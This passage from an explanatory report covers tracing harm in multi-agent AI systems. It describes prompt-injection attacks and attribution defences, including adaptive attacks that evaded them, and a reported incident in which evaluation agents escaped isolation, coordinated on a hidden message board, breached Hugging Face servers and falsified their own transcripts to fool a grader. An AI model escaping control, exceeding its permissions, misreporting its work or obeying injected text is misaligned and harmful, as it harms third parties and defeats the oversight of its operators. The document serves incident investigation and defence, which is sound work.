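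The difference matters if a company uses the answer to decide where to restart a run. Shen and colleagues calculate that restarting at the measured point would raise the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model had named would lower it by three to eight points.

This experiment used one coding agent at a time, so it included no handoffs. The failed runs came from only 21 of the 150 tasks, because the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed the others. The researchers also had to drop runs they could not rebuild exactly. Rebuilding a past state would probably be harder in a chain of agents that read live mail and share a memory.

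A replay can also mislead if it restores only part of the system's earlier state. Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 2. Changing the log to show that the agent kept the file would not bring the file back, so the next agents would work from a log that doesn't match the disk. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the investigator has to restart from before step 2 or restore the file as well.

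Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a less obvious gap when they saved and restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. When tools failed 5% of the time, nine restored runs differed from the original run, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. Five restored copies of the same state always matched one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem.

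The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Saving that position removed every difference. None of the differences had changed the final result, and the test does not show how much they would affect a real agent. Still, an investigator should replay a run unchanged and compare it with the original before testing a repair, because otherwise a replay error could look like the repair's effect.

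Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts, because its responses can vary. As with the staff survey, the investigator then has to compare many runs with the repair against many without it. If the true success rates were 40% and 60%, the investigator would need about 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

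## How is harm traced to its source when honest agents passed it on?

The search for a decisive error assumes that one of the agents made a mistake. In an attack, every agent may be honest, meaning it tries to carry out the instructions it believes it has received, while the harmful intention comes from outside. In the phishing example, the email is the source, the planning agent is the carrier, and the mail agent is the actor that sends the messages.

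To decide what to do next, an investigator who knows these roles also has to answer three questions that can have different answers: what caused the mailing, who could have stopped it, and who is accountable for it.

| | Part in causing the mailing | Chance to stop it | Can it answer for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Wrote the hidden instruction | Could have left the company alone | Yes, if anyone finds them |
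| Planning agent | Passed the instruction on | Could have treated the email as information only | No |
| Data agent | Supplied the addresses | Could have refused to release the whole list | No |
| Mail agent | Sent the messages | Could have waited for a person's approval | No |
| Company | Connected the agents and gave them permissions | Could have required approval for mass mailings | Yes |
| Maker of the model | Built a model that obeyed text in an email | Could have made the model more resistant | Perhaps |

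Software cannot pay compensation or defend a decision in court, so only people and organisations can answer for the harm. Tracing methods deal mainly with what caused it.

### Comparing the agent's steps with the request

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts after an incident, from one action that somebody has noticed. In its example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a web page and upload it to a code repository. The page contains a hidden instruction. Between the legitimate steps, the agent registers the attacker's login key, reads received emails, verifies the repository account and clears its own working memory. Clearing the memory takes no input, so no data connects that step to the key. An auditor who has noticed only the cleared memory needs another way to find the key and revoke it.

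AgentTracer looks for steps that serve a purpose the user never had:

1. It finds the noticed action in the logs and goes back to the user's last request before it.
2. A language model reads the reasoning that the agent wrote before each tool call. It extracts what the agent relied on, what it meant to do and what it expected to get. AgentTracer uses this to connect the successful tool calls in a graph.
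3. It works out what the request permits. Permission to send a report to an auditor includes finding and reading the report, but not sending it to anyone else. A reference list covering 11 kinds of operation supplies these unstated steps and limits.
4. It checks the action, target and conditions of each call, and flags any call that fits no part of the request.
5. It follows the flagged calls backwards from the noticed action. If the path starts with outside content, AgentTracer reports that content as the source. Otherwise it does not report an injection, since the agent may simply have misunderstood.

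Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks from two benchmarks, each hidden among the logs of 1,800 ordinary requests. In 94% of the attacks, it found the exact log line where the hostile text entered. On average, it recovered 90% of an attack's tool calls, and 94% of the calls it reported belonged to the attack.

They also used 100 attacks to compare it with other methods, including Agent-BOM and NeuroTaint, both described earlier; AgentArmor, which analyses a run as if it were a computer program; and AuthGraph, the dual-graph method described below.

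| Method | Entry point found | Attack steps recovered | Reported steps that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Codex, a general agent reading the logs | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |

The size of AgentTracer's lead is uncertain. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the other methods from their published descriptions, and AuthGraph is meant to block actions during a run, not to reconstruct an attack afterwards. The test also gave every method the harmful action to start from, which in practice somebody has to notice first.

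On 100 runs without an attack, AgentTracer wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate connections between steps (3.5%). These errors could affect as many as 13 of the 100 runs. Most would probably do little harm, because AgentTracer reports an injection only when flagged steps link outside content to the noticed action. But the researchers did not run the final tracing step on these runs, so they did not measure how often it would wrongly identify a document as the source of an injection.

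The method also needs the agent's written reasoning, which some agents do not record and which may not give the real reason for an action. When Yao and colleagues linked the calls in time order instead, the share of entry points found fell from 91% to 74% on a different set of 100 attacks.

AgentTracer would have another problem in the phishing chain. The request closest to the mass mailing is the planning agent's message to the mail agent, and the mail agent did exactly what that message asked, so comparing its actions with that request would show no drift. Tracing the harm across the handoff would require a record of the original request from a person, or evidence that no person had made one.

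### Weakening the text and trying again

Another approach is to change the suspect text and check whether the agent still tries to act. NeuroTaint does this as part of its analysis of a finished run, while *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) does it before each tool call. *AttriGuard* is based on the idea that outside content normally supplies facts for a task the user has chosen, whereas an injection also causes the agent's decision to act.

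When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard reruns the model with the same past actions, but with outside content that a language model has rewritten to sound less like a command. For example, an order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text recommends sending one. If the second run does not propose an equivalent call, AttriGuard blocks the original. The two calls' inputs may differ slightly if a language model judges that the call still fits the user's task.

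The quantity behind the test is the control effect:

control effect = log P(call with the original content) − log P(call with weakened content)

Suppose the planning agent asks for all staff addresses with a probability of 0.9 after reading the original email and 0.09 after reading the weakened one. The control effect is ln(0.9 / 0.09), or about 2.3. For a genuine survey that the personnel department requested, both probabilities might be 0.9, which would make the effect zero. These probabilities are not available from commercial models, so AttriGuard reruns the agent once and checks only whether it still makes the call.

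In He and colleagues' main tests on AgentDojo, no attack with a fixed wording succeeded. They then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model and in six with Llama 3.3. In every successful case, the goal was to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker had learned to replace the command with a mention that more information was available there. Visiting the site then looked like a reasonable part of the user's task, so the defence allowed the call.

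In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) later found that 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks got past AttriGuard on average, depending on the model, and that it interfered with 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. They used different models and a larger set of attacks, and were comparing AttriGuard with their own system. Even so, the 0% in the original paper is probably too optimistic for general use.

Their system, AgentSentry, dates from February 2026, and they have since revised it. It is unrelated to Agent-Sentry, the system with the hop-depth measure. Whenever a tool returns new content, AgentSentry can compare four versions of the next step without carrying out any of them.

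| | Original content | Content without the suspect passages |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | What is the agent about to do? | Does it still want to do that? |
| Neutral test question | What does the content itself tell the agent to do? | Does that instruction disappear? |

The test question also requires the model to quote any passages meant to direct the agent, and AgentSentry removes those passages for the right-hand column. It raises an alarm if the agent's planned action and the content's own instruction both disappear. It also runs two checks for influence that builds up over three tool results or takes effect later. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned content instead of stopping.

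In one test, a calendar entry told an agent to read the user's unread email, forward it and delete the evidence. The agent's first two planned actions served the user's request for a lunch appointment, and both remained after the cleaning. The third, reading the unread email, no longer appeared, so AgentSentry withheld it. The agent then created the appointment.

None of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry with any of the three models tested. AgentSentry interfered with 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Longer attacks, in which the instruction took effect after a delay, passed through memory or came in several pieces, were harder to stop. In 96 runs of such attacks, 11 succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard.

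Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks to exploit how AgentSentry works. Nineteen of these worked on an undefended agent, and two still worked with AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact and contained no command for AgentSentry to remove. This weakness could be worse in a chain of agents, because the planning agent might turn the email's command into a plain statement that today's notice goes to all staff. The mail agent would then receive that statement as a fact from an agent it trusts.

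### When the record repeats the attacker's story

A language model that builds an influence graph also has to read the hostile text. If a hostile email claims that the personnel director approved a mailing, the model may draw an arrow from the director to the mailing, and the graph would then contain the attacker's account of what caused it.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) describes AuthGraph, a system that builds one graph from the run and a second from the user's request and the list of available tools. The model that makes the second graph has not read any outside content, so an injection cannot influence it. AuthGraph then compares the first graph, which shows what happened, with the second, which shows what the user authorised.

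In the AuthGraph example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A poisoned hotel listing recommends the flight code EVIL-123. The authorisation graph permits the agent to book a flight but requires the flight code to come from the flight search. AuthGraph checks the original results of that search, finds only FL-456 and FL-789, and blocks the booking. Checking only which tool the agent used would have missed the attack, because the user had asked it to book a flight.

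AuthGraph takes only the list of tool calls from the first graph. It ignores the arrows meant to show why the agent made each choice and checks the original text instead. This protects it from false explanations, but it also means the test results are not evidence that a language model can reconstruct causes accurately.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced successful attacks from 40% to 1%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, successful attacks fell from 39% to 2%. AuthGraph cannot detect a false flight code if the attacker has poisoned the flight search itself. The separation also breaks down when a task depends on what the agent finds, such as answering urgent emails, because the planner then reads that content and extends the authorisation graph during the run. A list of permitted tools limits the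 extension, but hostile text can still influence choices within that list.

The next table shows the overhead of the three methods that work during a run. The increases are a better guide than the seconds because the studies used different models and tasks.

| Method | Time per task without it | Time per task with it | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 | 14 s | 41 s | 2.0 times, excluding helper models |
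| AgentSentry, under attack | 26 s | 50 s | 2.0 times |
| AgentSentry, harmless tasks | 17 s | 38 s | 2.5 times |
| AuthGraph | 5 s | 10 s | 4.2 times |

AgentTracer works after the event, so it delays nothing. Yao and colleagues report only relative figures for the resources it uses. Letting a model search the whole log history instead would take 31% more time and 51% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process and suppliers charge for).

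All the tests of these four methods used single agents, and Wang and colleagues state that AuthGraph's current design does not cover flows between agents. A company could apply AttriGuard or AgentSentry to the planning agent, which reads the email directly. Applying either to the mail agent is harder, because treating messages from other agents as trusted leaves the attack intact, while treating them as outside content weakens the instructions the mail agent is supposed to follow.

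### Two agents and one harm

Removing a suspected cause and rerunning the chain works well when the harm depended on that cause, but it can fail when two causes were each sufficient. Suppose the planning agent and a calendar agent each forward the attacker's complete request to the mail agent, and either message alone would have led to the mailing. If an investigator removes only one of the messages, the mailing still happens. Testing one agent at a time therefore finds no cause, even though removing both messages would have prevented the harm.

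AgentSentry could mistake an attacker's instruction for the user's own wish if the instruction appears in both a new email and an older note. It cleans the new content but keeps the earlier history, so the copy in the note may still trigger the action. Zhang and colleagues list attacker text outside the cleaned content among the system's practical limits. AttriGuard avoids the problem by weakening all the outside content at once, but this does not show which copy caused the action.

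In the opposite case, the harm requires both agents, as in the conjunctive attacks described earlier. For example, the mail agent might need text from the planning agent and addresses from the data agent. Removing either contribution prevents the mailing, so both agents count as causes under this test.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that handles both cases. An agent's degree of responsibility is

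1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other contributions that would have to change before the harm depended on this agent. If both agents were needed, the harm already depends on each of them, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If either was enough, the investigator must first remove the other agent's contribution. Then k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. With ten agents that were each sufficient, the degree would be 1/10.

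The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to share the gains of cooperation. Applied to harm, an agent's Shapley value is the amount of harm it adds when the agents are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Order A, B | A adds 0, B adds 1 | A adds 1, B adds 0 |
| Order B, A | B adds 0, A adds 1 | B adds 1, A adds 0 |
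| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility of each | 1 | 1/2 |

The degree of responsibility is more useful than the Shapley value for repairs. A value of 1 means that correcting this agent alone would have prevented the harm, while 1/2 means that one other contribution would have had to change as well. The Shapley value does not show this difference, but its shares always add up to the total harm, so it suits dividing a bill. Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, for example when both agents were needed to cause the harm.

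Shapley values can also use probabilities, which suits agents that behave differently from run to run. Suppose A alone leads to the harm in 20% of runs, B alone never does, and together they do in 60%. A adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 40 points. B adds nothing if it comes first and 40 points if it comes second, so its share is 20. The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents can form 1,024 combinations, so testing each combination 100 times would take 102,400 runs.

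Neither number measures fault. If the mailing needed all three agents in the phishing example, the data agent has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3, although it only answered a routine query. The Shapley value also depends on how the company divides the work. If the company splits the planning agent into one agent that reads the mail and another that makes the plan, there are four necessary agents, each with a Shapley value of 1/4. The two new agents then have a combined share of 1/2, up from 1/3, for the same work.

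### Who asked, and who signed?

A company needs records that connect each action with a person's authority. Shared accounts and borrowed logins blur that connection. A delegation record keeps the identities of both the person and the agents, and travels with the task. It should contain:

- the person who made the original request
- what that person allowed, and until when
- every agent that passed the task on
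- what each agent allowed the next one to do, which should never exceed its own permission

Existing login technology can carry some of the information needed to trace harm to its source. For example, the OAuth standard for exchanging access tokens has one field for the user and another for the party acting on the user's behalf, and the second field can include earlier parties in the chain.

Suppose an employee asks the planning agent only to summarise the morning's mail. The delegation record allows the agent to read mail, so the data agent can refuse its request for every staff address. The protection is much weaker if the planning agent has a general permission to send internal notices, because that permission would cover the phishing messages. The record would still show that no employee had asked for the mailing, which would help distinguish it from a genuine staff survey.

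Digital signatures make such records harder to forge. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character has changed, so a valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact message. Checking signatures would expose many of the planted messages discussed earlier, unless the attacker had stolen the key.

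A signature does not show why the agent sent the message. In the phishing example, the planning agent would correctly sign its request for the staff addresses, and the data agent would correctly verify it. Every signature in the chain would be valid and the attack would still succeed. If the planning agent had wrongly recorded the personnel director as the origin of the request, its signature on that false record would also be valid.

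### Should the deployer or the suppliers pay?

The main argument for holding the deployer responsible, whatever the technical cause, is that it had control over the system. The company that runs the agents decided to connect a public mailbox to the staff database and the outgoing mail. It could have narrowed the permissions or required a person to approve mass mailings. It is also the party an injured person can most easily identify. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

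Holding the deployer responsible also means the victim doesn't have to wait for a technical finding that may be wrong. Even the best methods described earlier identified the decisive step in fewer than half of the failures in Who&When. If compensation depended on naming the right agent, a company could make claims harder to win by adding more agents and suppliers to the chain.

The argument for dividing responsibility is that deployers cannot control everything. They usually cannot retrain a supplier's model to ignore instructions in emails, or inspect an update to a guardrail before it takes effect. A supplier with a thousand customers can fix a fault once for all of them, but has less reason to do so if the customers are always held responsible. A small deployer may also have had no realistic way to discover the fault.

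Dividing the cost of the harm among suppliers is difficult in practice. Under Shapley values, a supplier whose component counts as one agent would have an advantage over a competitor whose component counts as three. Each supplier also holds records that the others need, and has an incentive to show that the fault lay elsewhere.

The two arguments are compatible if the deployer compensates the injured people first and then recovers part of the cost from its suppliers. An error in tracing would then affect how the companies split the cost, but would not leave the injured people unpaid. The deployer's contracts would have to require suppliers to keep their records and hand them over after an incident. Otherwise, the deployer may be able to prove what a supplier's agent sent but not where the hidden instruction came from.

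## What have real incidents and deployed monitoring shown?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which had to trace the attack without knowing who was behind it. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to reach one another and outside systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

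The plan to break into Hugging Face developed among the agents themselves, whereas the phishing example began with a hostile email. The case is unusually well documented because the operator, the victim and outside investigators have all published accounts.

### Three warnings that nobody joined

OpenAI had at least three signs of trouble before the attack. Two involved an improvised message board made up of notes that agents left for one another on an internal server for software packages.

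| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The evidence did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
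| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an unauthorised administrator account on the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The monitoring tool had raised an alert in June, but the company did not connect it with the other two signs.

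Rebuilding the server also erased the board, including many of the messages that could have shown how the agents began cooperating. By 8 July, agents had started a new board.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. But they are easier to recognise in hindsight, and OpenAI has not published how many similar false alarms its staff received.

### How two investigations became one

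Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, and says that correlating those signals revealed the attack. At the time of publication, it knew that the attacker was a system of autonomous agents, but not which model they used or who ran them.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led it to the ExploitGym agents. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role in the breach because Hugging Face had already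 revoked the credentials.

On 20 July, three matches connected the two investigations:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found.
- The name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So did the outside account where the agents had stored their files.

The matching credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face user credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials were among those. The server name pointed to OpenAI in particular, and the shared account made a coincidence very unlikely.

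OpenAI's investigation began with an alert about a separate series of events, in which the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. The two attacks happened in the same month, but responders connected them by examining what the agents had stored.

On 26 May, OpenAI agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. The operator, the target and the use of exposed credentials were the same as in July, but OpenAI reports no evidence of a connection and says the May activity came from an unrelated research job. Software that grouped events by those three features would probably have treated the two as one incident.

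### What connected the agents to one another?

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, mainly examining a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's reasoning and actions. They reassembled the message board's 1.2 million entries into more than 70,000 messages and files.

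The investigators connected the two sets by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They also looked for the action that created each of 100 randomly chosen messages. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected because they contained signs of the intrusion, so this sample could not show what share of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI later searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board's location, which gave a much better basis for counting the agents involved.

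About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board (58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small share of all the agents, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

One of several coordinating agents handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share among all agents could be between about 15% and 50%.

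The table compares the evidence each group of investigators had. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's later technical timeline. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* is an analysis by HiddenLayer, a security company, of what the agents left in public.

| Investigator | Main records | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
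| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs, and agent logs recovered from an outside server that the agents had used | About 17,600 actions by the attacker |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, the message board, security alerts and the files in the outside account | Which models were involved and what they were working on |
| Wijk and colleagues | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts | How agents recruited and directed one another |
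| HiddenLayer | More than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories | Some of the tools and data that the agents used |

Hugging Face's logs were not enough to trace the intrusion to the agents' original task without OpenAI's records. OpenAI had not learned from its own logs that one of the many outside services its agents contacted was under attack.

### Could the investigators trust the records?

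Agents had altered some of the transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, so they worked on ways to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. Every case the researchers noticed was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out better-hidden changes, and their search had missed at least one case they knew about.

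OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The monitors may use a different set of logs, but neither publication resolves the question. Both came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

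The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The agents could have edited old messages before then, though the investigators thought this unlikely.

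Because nobody could read so many long transcripts in six days, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model, which raises the shared-model problem described earlier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that their analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. Other analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data or invented differences between two datasets.

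Hugging Face also used a language model, GLM-5.2, to reconstruct the attack and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company reports that the work took hours instead of days, but gives no error rate.

### What remains uncertain about the cause

Investigators still disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that most were looking for information about the grader. By then, many agents already had the answers they needed to submit but believed the grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

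Both explanations fit what the agents took from Hugging Face. Only the agents' written reasoning, which is not always reliable, favours the second.

Impossible tasks clearly contributed to agents' use of the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). But agents with unsolved tasks also tended to keep working for longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from frustration with the task and how much from the extra time.

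OpenAI also blames training. It found that agents had been rewarded for solving tasks by unintended means, and that this behaviour became more common during a training run for the main research model. Some of the July agents used a model trained while the earlier message board existed. The board could therefore have influenced those agents through training, and a graph of the July events would not show that influence.

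Outsiders have not been able to test this explanation. The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators could not rerun the main model under different conditions because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI reports that in a related experiment, models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than a factor of 100 when they received the instructions and software used in its commercial products. That suggests the test conditions mattered a great deal, but OpenAI calls this work preliminary, and it did not replay the incident.

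It is hard to say which agent started the gathering, because more than one could have caused it. One agent created the main board, but others had opened a smaller one on the same server about five hours earlier. If the main board's creator had never posted, the rest might have gathered on the smaller board instead.

It is unclear what ended the attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 of the main coordinators identified in the analysis. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process stopped them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, after activity had already fallen sharply. An analyst who saw only Hugging Face's logs could easily overestimate how much its response did to end the attack.

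### A campaign with people behind it

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers' software divided the work among several Claude agents, so each received a technical task that could look legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions.

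Anthropic said it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. This is consistent with the argument for judging a series of requests as a whole instead of judging each one separately. Anthropic did not publish the rule that triggered the alert, how long the campaign had run before the alert, or how often the same rule flags legitimate security testers.

Outsiders could verify very little of the public report. It did not name the victims or publish the evidence for the link to China, and it contained no technical traces, such as network addresses or file hashes, that other companies could look for in their own logs. Anthropic could see requests from all the agents because they all used its model. Few defenders have that advantage, and each victim would have seen only its own part of the campaign.

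The agents' reports were unreliable here too, and an investigator who relied on them would have recorded some thefts that never happened. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

### What have operators measured?

The Hugging Face incident provides some real detection and response times, although they come from a single case. All times are in UTC.

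| Start | End | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first obtain data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July, 04:38 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered, 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days and 10 hours |
| Agents first obtain data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July, 04:38 | The alert that started OpenAI's investigation, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days and 7 hours |
| The alert that started OpenAI's investigation, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours and 34 minutes |

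Hugging Face's disclosure does not include the time of the first alert, so the first row is not the company's detection time. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

In the last row, the alert was correct, but agents still read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems less than three hours later, before OpenAI began to stop the evaluation. Some of these secrets were credentials for the monitoring tool.

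OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It also claims that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved its reasoning monitors after studying this incident, so it is no longer a fair test of them.

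None of the published accounts of the incident gives a false-alarm rate for a monitor in daily use, so it is also hard to judge whether the pause rule is workable. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents at once and the monitor wrongly raised a serious alert for one harmless agent in 1,000, staff would have 20 false alarms to investigate, each within 30 minutes.

Product claims are even weaker evidence. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, and it lists rules that customers can switch on for each stage. This may be useful advice, since many of the agents' actions resembled those of human intruders. But matching rules to an attack after it happened doesn't show whether they would have led anyone to act in time, or how often they interrupt ordinary work.

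Some evidence from the incident supports keeping a baseline of how agents normally use shared systems. The part of the package server that held the board contained about 18.8 million entries besides the messages. After a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues thought fewer than 5% of these looked like ordinary use. Even a simple comparison with a normal week might have exposed a difference that large, though it would not have shown which agents were planning an attack. An operator who set the baseline after the board appeared in May could also have mistaken the misuse for normal activity.

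### What should companies share after an attack?

Hugging Face and OpenAI were already in contact on 17 July, three days before they discovered the link. They might have discovered it sooner by exchanging a short list of server names, outside accounts and stolen credentials, if Hugging Face had already extracted those details from its logs. BinaryShield's method of comparing prompts would have helped little, because Hugging Face had no copy of the agents' instructions.

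Companies could safely compare stolen credentials by exchanging hashes, since a long random credential has too many possible values for an outsider to try them all. Server names are easier to guess, so a company may prefer to share those only with an investigator it trusts.

METR has called for independent investigations after serious incidents. According to the news site The Decoder, the questions METR wants answered include which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

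The OpenAI investigation shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI agreed on the questions with them, set the dates they could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that the report discloses any removals that were important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

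Evidence can also disappear before anyone knows that it matters, as the first message board did. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Preservation requests can't recover evidence that is already gone, so a company should copy a compromised server's contents before rebuilding it, even if the damage looks minor.

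Responders also need AI models that can analyse the evidence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem until OpenAI switched off the relevant filters for them. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, which also keeps stolen credentials and private data on their own systems.
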